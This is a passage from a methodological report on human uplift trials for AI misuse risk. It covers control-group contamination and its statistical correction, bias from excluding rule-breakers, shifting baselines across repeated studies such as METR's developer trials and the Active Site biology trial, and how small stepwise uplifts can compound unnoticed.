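Surveys can also miss help that passes from one participant to another, which Paskov and colleagues call spillover. A control participant who gets a tip from a friend in the AI arm may not know that it came from a chatbot, and would truthfully report never having used one. Researchers can limit spillover by putting the two arms in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did, or by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places.

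Medical researchers have dealt with contamination for longer. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental-health trials, found that typically about one in eight controls had received the treatment under test. The share could well be higher in an unsupervised AI trial, because chatbots are so easy to get. As a precaution, those mental-health trials commonly told participants only about the treatment they would receive. AI researchers could likewise not tell controls that another group has a chatbot, if their ethics board agrees.

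Rewarding participants for succeeding at the task would also give controls a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out, so a trial that pays for success should supervise all of its controls' work. Hong and colleagues instead paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol.

### Correcting for a few rule-breakers

Whether to correct for contamination depends on the research question. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that researchers may want to factor out contamination when they are comparing the treatment with a world where it is unavailable, as in some drug licensing decisions. Trials of total uplift need the same correction. In trials of marginal uplift, controls are meant to have existing AI tools, so their use of these tools is not contamination.

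Suppose 40% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points, or 2x. If 15% of controls secretly use AI as effectively as the AI arm does, the control group's success rate is 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 40%, or 23%. The measured uplift falls to 17 points, or 1.74x. The table shows the effect of other shares of controls using AI.

| Controls who use AI | Control score | Difference | Ratio |
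|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 2.00x |
| 5% | 21% | 19 points | 1.90x |
| 15% | 23% | 17 points | 1.74x |
| 30% | 26% | 14 points | 1.54x |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points | 1.33x |

Rule-breaking also makes the uplift harder to detect. If no controls use AI, a trial needs about 80 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of controls use AI, it needs about 115 per arm.

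Researchers correct the difference by dividing it by the share of controls who followed the rules, which gives 17 / 0.85 = 20 points. This works because the controls who broke the rules would have used AI in either arm, and randomisation puts about the same share of such people in each. They have AI in both arms, so they add nothing to the difference. The 17 points come from the other 85% of people, whose uplift must be 20 points.

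Correcting the ratio also requires an estimate of the control group's unaided success rate. If the rule-breakers succeeded at the AI arm's average rate, they account for 6 of the control group's 23 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 17 points by 0.85, the share of the group that followed the rules, gives an unaided success rate of 20% and a ratio of 2x.

Medical statisticians call the correction a contamination-adjusted intention-to-treat analysis. *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention*, the protocol for a trial of a maternal health scheme in Madagascar, includes one as a planned secondary analysis. The main analysis compares women according to the area they live in, whether or not they used the scheme. The secondary analysis also accounts for women in the intervention areas who never used it. In an AI trial, the equivalent is to divide the intention-to-treat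 estimate by the difference between the two arms' rates of AI use, which is 0.75 if 90% of the AI arm and 15% of the control arm use AI.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two of the 77 people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without using the models. About 97% of the AI arm therefore used AI, compared with 5% of the internet arm according to the survey. Dividing the uplift in cell culture by the difference between these rates, 0.92, raises it from 13.6 points to about 14.8. If the survey answers are accurate, this overcorrects, because none of the four people in the internet arm who admitted using AI had used it in more than a quarter of sessions.

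### What the correction assumes

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many controls used AI. If 15% used it but only 10% admit it, dividing the observed 17-point difference by 0.90 gives 18.9 points instead of 20.

It also assumes that rule-breakers get as much help as they would have had in the AI arm, but a few hurried questions on a phone may help less. If the 15% succeeded 30% of the time instead of 40%, the control score would be 21.5%. Dividing the 18.5-point difference by 0.85 would then give 21.8 points, which is slightly too high.

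Assignment to an arm must also affect people only through their use of AI. The guidelines describe two ways this can fail. Controls who know that others have AI may work harder to match them, which shrinks the measured uplift, or lose heart, which inflates it. The correction removes neither effect.

Even if these assumptions hold, the corrected figure applies only to people who follow the rules. If the people who break them would gain most from AI, the average uplift across everyone is larger.

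The correction doesn't make the result more precise either. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 17-point difference runs from about 4 to 30 points. After the correction it runs from about 5 to 35, and accounting for uncertainty about the 15% would widen it further.

### Why excluding rule-breakers can bias the result

Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest removing controls who broke the rules by using AI. This is simpler than correcting the measured difference between the arms, but people who break the rules may differ from people who don't. Researchers can't also remove the people in the AI arm who would have broken the rules as controls, because everyone in that arm is allowed to use AI and nobody can tell who those people are.

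Suppose again that 15 of 100 controls use AI, that 20 of the 100 would have succeeded without AI, and that the AI arm scores 40%. The true uplift is 20 points. The table shows what happens when researchers drop those 15 controls and compare the remaining 85 with the whole AI arm.

| Who breaks the rules | Their success rate without AI | Success rate of the other 85 | Uplift after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
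| People like everyone else | 20% | 20% | 20 points |
| People who are stuck | 0% | 23.5% | 16.5 points |
| The most able people | 40% | 16.5% | 23.5 points |

Excluding the four people in the trial by Hong and colleagues could have had only a limited effect on the cell-culture result. Removing them would have raised the difference from 13.6 points to about 16 if all four had succeeded, or lowered it to about 10.5 if all four had failed.

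For the trial's main outcome, the check is weaker than it sounds. Only five controls completed all three core tasks. In the most extreme case, all four rule-breakers were among those five, and excluding them would leave one success among 72 controls against four among 77 people in the AI arm. The ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the controls' would rise from 0.79x to 3.7x, but the difference would still not be significant (P ≈ 0.2). With so few successes, the trial's conclusion would probably have been the same whatever the four had done.

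Regrouping people by whether they actually used AI has a similar problem. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American doctors six medical cases each. The doctors handled two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chatbot available, and two with any tool they liked. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was even larger between cases in which doctors had used AI and cases in which they hadn't.

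Some of that increase is expected, because people who ignore the AI dilute its measured effect. But the doctors chose when to use it, so the larger gap may partly reflect which doctors used it and on which cases. The regrouping also counted every case in the conventional condition as AI-free, so it could not detect doctors there who broke the rules and used AI.

*Randomised controlled trials and clinical maternity care* explains that statisticians can adjust such comparisons for differences between the groups, but only by making untestable assumptions like those in observational studies. Correcting with random assignment, as in the division by 0.85, doesn't require measuring those differences. The guidelines use the corrected estimate only as a check on the main analysis. If researchers do exclude people, they should set the exclusion rules beforehand and report the results with and without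 the exclusions.

### When every control gets a little help

Now suppose nobody breaks a rule, but AI summaries and AI-written pages raise every control participant's chance of success from 20% to 23%. The AI arm still scores 40%. These scores are the same as in the example with 15% rule-breaking, but the logs contain no violations and every control participant truthfully reports never opening a chatbot.

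The correction doesn't work here. If researchers count none of the controls as AI users, the difference stays at 17 points. If they count all of them, the two arms have the same rate of use, so the correction divides by zero. In a two-arm trial, researchers can't tell whether AI raised the control group's score by 3 points or the group would have scored 23% without it.

Researchers could count how many AI summaries each control participant saw and check whether those who saw more did better. But people who search more see more summaries, and they may succeed because they are more persistent.

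A third arm, with an internet cleaned of AI-written content, would measure how much background exposure to AI affects control scores. If controls score 23% with ordinary search and 20% with the cleaned internet, background exposure adds 3 points. This estimate leaves out the effect of any AI-written pages that survive the cleaning. It also misses what participants learned from chatbots before the trial, because that knowledge is present in every arm.

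A trial would need about 2,900 people in each control arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 3 points. With 100 in each, the margin of error would be about 11 points, which is too wide to use the estimate as a correction. The cleaned arm is more useful as the control for the main comparison, where it gives the full 20-point difference directly, provided that the AI arm also uses the cleaned internet.

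### Small uplift as evidence of safety

Contamination matters most when a trial finds little uplift and a company uses the result to argue that its model is safe. If a trial finds a large uplift despite contamination, the true uplift is probably larger, and the case for safeguards stands. If it finds a small uplift, the model may give little help, or the controls may also have had help. In the example above, a company that requires stronger safeguards at 2x would measure 1.74x and conclude that its model was below the limit. Paskov and colleagues warn that studies with weak foundations can produce false confidence of this kind.

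Researchers can calculate how many controls would have had to break the rules and use AI to overturn a reassuring result. Suppose the top of the confidence interval for uplift is 10 points, and the company would need stronger safeguards at 15. Rule-breaking could hide a 15-point uplift only if at least a third of controls had used AI (1 − 10/15 = 1/3). That is implausible if participants worked on monitored devices in a supervised room and 5% admitted using AI, but much less so if they worked at home for two months.

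If the top of the interval is 14 points, 7% contamination is enough to raise it to 15. That rate is only slightly higher than the share who admitted using AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and about half the typical rate in the mental-health trials. A company with this result can't claim to have ruled out a 15-point uplift unless it has good evidence that almost none of its controls used AI.

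This calculation doesn't cover background exposure, which a trial without a cleaned arm can't measure.

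## Repeating a study after the baseline has moved

Even an uncontaminated control group shows only how one set of people performed at one time. In summer 2025, 6.6% of the novices with AI-free web access completed all three core tasks in the Active Site trial. A company testing a new model in 2027 might want to reuse that figure instead of paying for another control group. The comparison would be fair only if a control group recruited in 2027 would score about the same, and it might not.

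### Why control results go out of date

The web changes between studies, even for a control group that can't use AI tools. People publish better videos, papers and software, which helps the control group, while AI-written filler makes good pages harder to find. Either effect could be larger, so a designer can't correct an old control score by assuming it would rise a little each year.

Participants also change between studies. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results, because the participants would know more about using language models. Another expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but possibly much more after six months of learning. An unchanged model can therefore give more uplift in a later trial.

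Familiarity with AI can also lower the control group's scores. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading comprehension, people who lost the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If regular chatbot users react the same way, a control group recruited today will score lower than a similar group would have in 2021, and the uplift will look larger. But these effects followed short sessions, and the participants had just lost a tool they were using. Controls in an eight-week trial might recover in the first few days.

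A control group's results go out of date fastest when the group may use public chatbots, because free models keep improving. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most expired findings were about failures that newer models no longer show, such as inventing citations. They studied how the models behave, not how they affect people, but a control group that relied on a chatbot in 2024 would have met many of those failures.

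Trials are slow compared with model releases. Righetti, in his post for METR, counts four frontier model launches during the Active Site trial. Active Site's report on the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls for ongoing laboratory measurement.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) describes in detail the trial for which Becker and colleagues had trouble recruiting developers. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

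The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it calls these data very weak evidence of how much more.

Part of the problem was which developers joined and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had submitted when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of these.

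Losing a task affects a study differently depending on whether it happens before or after random assignment. Suppose developers have 100 tasks. Eighty take five hours with or without AI, and the other 20 take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Researchers put half of each kind in each arm.

| What happens to the 20 long tasks | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Time saved by AI |
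|---|---|---|---|
| Developers finish them all | 8.0 hours | 4.4 hours | 45% |
| Developers abandon the ten they must do without AI | 5.0 hours | 4.4 hours | 12% |
| Developers never submit them | 5.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 0% |

If developers never submit the long tasks, randomisation still works, and 0% is the correct estimate for the remaining 80 tasks but not for the developers' work as a whole. If they abandon tasks after assignment, the two arms no longer contain the same mix of tasks, so the estimate is wrong even for the tasks they submitted.

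Refusing to join a trial biases the result in the same way as holding back a task, because the people who expect most from AI stay away and the trial measures its effect only on everyone else. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, although it notes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the two trials. It attributes most of the refusals to higher expectations of AI, but the pay cut probably contributed, and a repeat that changes both the pay and the date can't separate the two causes.

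Nobody can recover the missing work from the remaining data, but in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst, TFD (2026), tried to estimate how much it matters. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. The largest estimated speed-up for any developer was 25%. When TFD assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the best cases in the data, the estimate rose to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to push the figure up and offers it only as a rough guide. The true figure could still be higher, since the missing developers may have gained more than anyone who took part.

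A misuse trial could have the same trouble. Novices who use chatbots for everything may not sign up if they have an even chance of spending eight weeks without one, and controls who get stuck may leave. If the outcome is pass or fail, researchers can count people who leave as failures, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned arm. But some controls who would have succeeded may leave out of boredom, and counting them as failures overstates the uplift. Researchers who measure time have no such simple rule, because people who leave have no finishing time.

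METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive sessions with higher pay should lose fewer people. A fixed task stops developers from holding tasks back, although they can still refuse to join. If each developer were assigned to use AI always or never, they would hold back fewer tasks, but more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR's November pilot combined a fixed task with an older model for the comparison group.

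Questionnaires need no comparison group. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI. Value can differ from speed, because AI leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. But respondents had to imagine how they would have worked without AI, and METR had already found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Novices in a misuse study would find this even harder, since they have never tried the task without AI.

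### Four ways to update a result

Suppose a trial in 2025 found that 10% of novices succeeded with web search and 20% with that year's best model, an uplift of 2x. In 2027, the developer has a new model and wants to know its uplift over web search. The table shows four ways to find out.

| Method | Arms that need new participants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun every arm | Web search, old model, new model | Cost and time |
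| Reuse the old control group | New model | People and the web have changed since 2025 |
| Repeat the old model's arm as a link | Old model, new model | The old model's advantage over web search may have changed |
| Put the old participants' questions to the new model | None | It tests the advice and leaves out the people |

Suppose novices in 2027 are better prepared, so that everyone's chance of success is 1.4 times what it would have been in 2025. If the researchers rerun every arm, they find 14% with web search, 28% with the old model and 42% with the new one, so the new model's uplift over web search is 3x. If they instead compare the new model's 42% with the old control group's 10%, they get 4.2x, which wrongly attributes the effect of the novices' better preparation to the model.

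Reusing the old control group also gives up the benefit of randomisation, because people were not randomly assigned to take part in 2025 or 2027. In the Active Site trial, people with higher reasoning scores did better at cell culture, so slightly more able recruits in the new study could make the new model look better than it is. Old controls are good enough only if the gap between the two groups is too large for such changes to explain. For example, if 60% succeeded with the new model and 10% succeeded in the old control group, the uplift would still be 2x even if a new control group did three times as well as the old one.

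The linking arm gives the right answer in this example. The new model beats the old one by 1.5x (42% against 28%), and the old one beat web search by 2x in 2025, so the new model's uplift over web search is 1.5 × 2, or 3x. But this estimate includes the random error of both trials. With 100 people in every arm, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3x to 6.7x. Splitting 200 new people between web search and the new model instead gives an interval of about 1.8x to 5.1x. The old model is therefore the better second arm only if the company also wants to compare the two models, or if too few people are willing to work without AI.

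The linking arm also has to stay the same, which is difficult with a model that a company hosts. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Some interviewees want companies to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. An open-weight model is a safer link because researchers can keep their own copy. For a web-search arm, they can save a collection of pages.

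Rerunning every arm is the most reliable method, and a second trial takes less effort than the first. Righetti says a team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial, but that much of the difficulty came from doing it for the first time. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. He proposes a trial about every six months that tests several models together, with quicker tests at each model release in between.

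Righetti limits this proposal to releases that companies can partly reverse, such as a hosted model whose safeguards they can tighten after a worrying result. He also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods that need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models appear. To avoid reusing old controls, researchers would have to keep recruiting new ones and compare each model only with the controls who joined in the same months.

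### New answers to old questions

Conversation logs from the AI arm record what people asked, so researchers can give the same problems to newer models and check the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues used the records of the 2025 Active Site trial in this way. Some people had read that trial's result as evidence that novices lack hands-on skills that no chatbot can supply. Others thought the mid-2025 models were too weak. If the first group is right, repeating the trial with newer models should change little, but if the second is right, the uplift should be larger.

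Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reconstructed participants' timelines and started with the planning step of the cloning task, which many people in the AI arm had got wrong. They chose this step because nobody could finish the task without getting it right and because they expected a model with enough information to give correct advice. They could also check each choice against the participants' notebooks.

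| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Bad advice probably explains some of the 31 failures at the planning step, and newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Mid-2025 models also handled badly written questions much worse than newer models do, which matters because novices often don't know what information to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find a larger uplift.

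As a rough calculation, if better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with the 16% who did complete it and 18% in the internet arm. The uplift on cloning would have been about 1.75x instead of 0.85x. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone follows good advice and that poor planners are as capable in the laboratory as good ones. However, it leaves out any better help that newer models might give during the laboratory work, or to the 17 people who never requested materials.

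Only a new trial can show how many people would succeed. Participants may ignore correct advice, misunderstand it or carry it out badly. Their later questions also depended on the old model's replies, so if a newer model had answered the first question differently, the rest of the conversation would have changed. The method also updates only the AI arm. The internet arm had no chatbot answers to compare with newer ones, so its 18% remains a figure from 2025.

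Researchers who use this method should include questions that the old models answered correctly, because testing only the old models' mistakes can reveal improvements but not new errors. With a balanced set of questions, the method is an inexpensive way to decide whether to repeat a trial. If the newer models give the same bad advice, a repeat will probably find a similar uplift, unless participants have become better at using AI.

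### Small steps that add up

If a company compares each model only with its predecessor, small uplifts can compound into a large one without triggering an alarm set at a fixed multiple such as 2x. For example, if 10% of novices succeed without AI and five releases in a row each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, about 37% succeed with the fifth model, although each comparison shows only a 1.3x uplift.

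| Release | Novices who succeed | Uplift over the step before | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.0% | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Second | 16.9% | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Third | 22.0% | 1.3x | 2.2x |
| Fourth | 28.6% | 1.3x | 2.9x |
| Fifth | 37.1% | 1.3x | 3.7x |

A company that acts only when a model shows 2x uplift over its predecessor would never act, even though the fifth model raises novices' success rate to 3.7 times the original 10%. If the company had compared each model with that original rate, it would have acted at the third release.

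One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this kind of unnoticed drift a "boiling frog" problem. Paskov and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that a study with an outdated baseline no longer reflects realistic conditions. A baseline fixed to a past year, as in OpenAI's policy, prevents the first problem but not the second.

A company that has only the five stepwise results can multiply them, but the product will be imprecise. With 100 people in each arm, the five trials would need 1,000 participants, and the 95% confidence interval around 3.7x would run from about 1x to 14x. A single trial of the fifth model against no AI would need 200 participants and give an interval from about 2x to 7x.

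Multiplying the results also assumes that each model's advantage over the one before is the same in every trial. Within one trial, the ratios multiply exactly. If web search, an old model and a new model score 10%, 20% and 30%, the ratios are 2x and 1.5x, and their product is the new model's 3x advantage over web search, because the old model's 20% cancels out. Across two trials, the old model has two different scores, so the product is correct only if its advantage over web search is the same in both.

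That advantage can shrink if the web improves more than people's use of the model. In the earlier example, the old model scored 28% in 2027. If web search had risen to 20% instead of 14%, the old model's advantage would have fallen from 2x to 1.4x. The linked calculation would still give 3x, but the new model's true uplift would be 2.1x (42% against 20%). The advantage can also grow if people have learned to use the old model better since the first trial, in which case the linked calculation gives too low a figure.

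Multiplying the uplifts from successive trials can give an impossible result if the task changes between them. Suppose a model raises success from 20% to 60% on a hard task in one trial, and a newer model raises it from 40% to 80% on an easier task in the next. The uplifts are 3x and 2x, so their product is 6x, but six times the original 20% is 120%.

A company can check the assumption by occasionally testing its newest model directly against the original control condition. If the result differs from the running product by more than chance would explain, the direct result is the better guide, provided researchers could still recruit a representative group to work without AI. The best time for this test is before the running product reaches the alarm. In the example, that is after the second release, when the product is 1.7x and one more step of the same size would take it past 2x.
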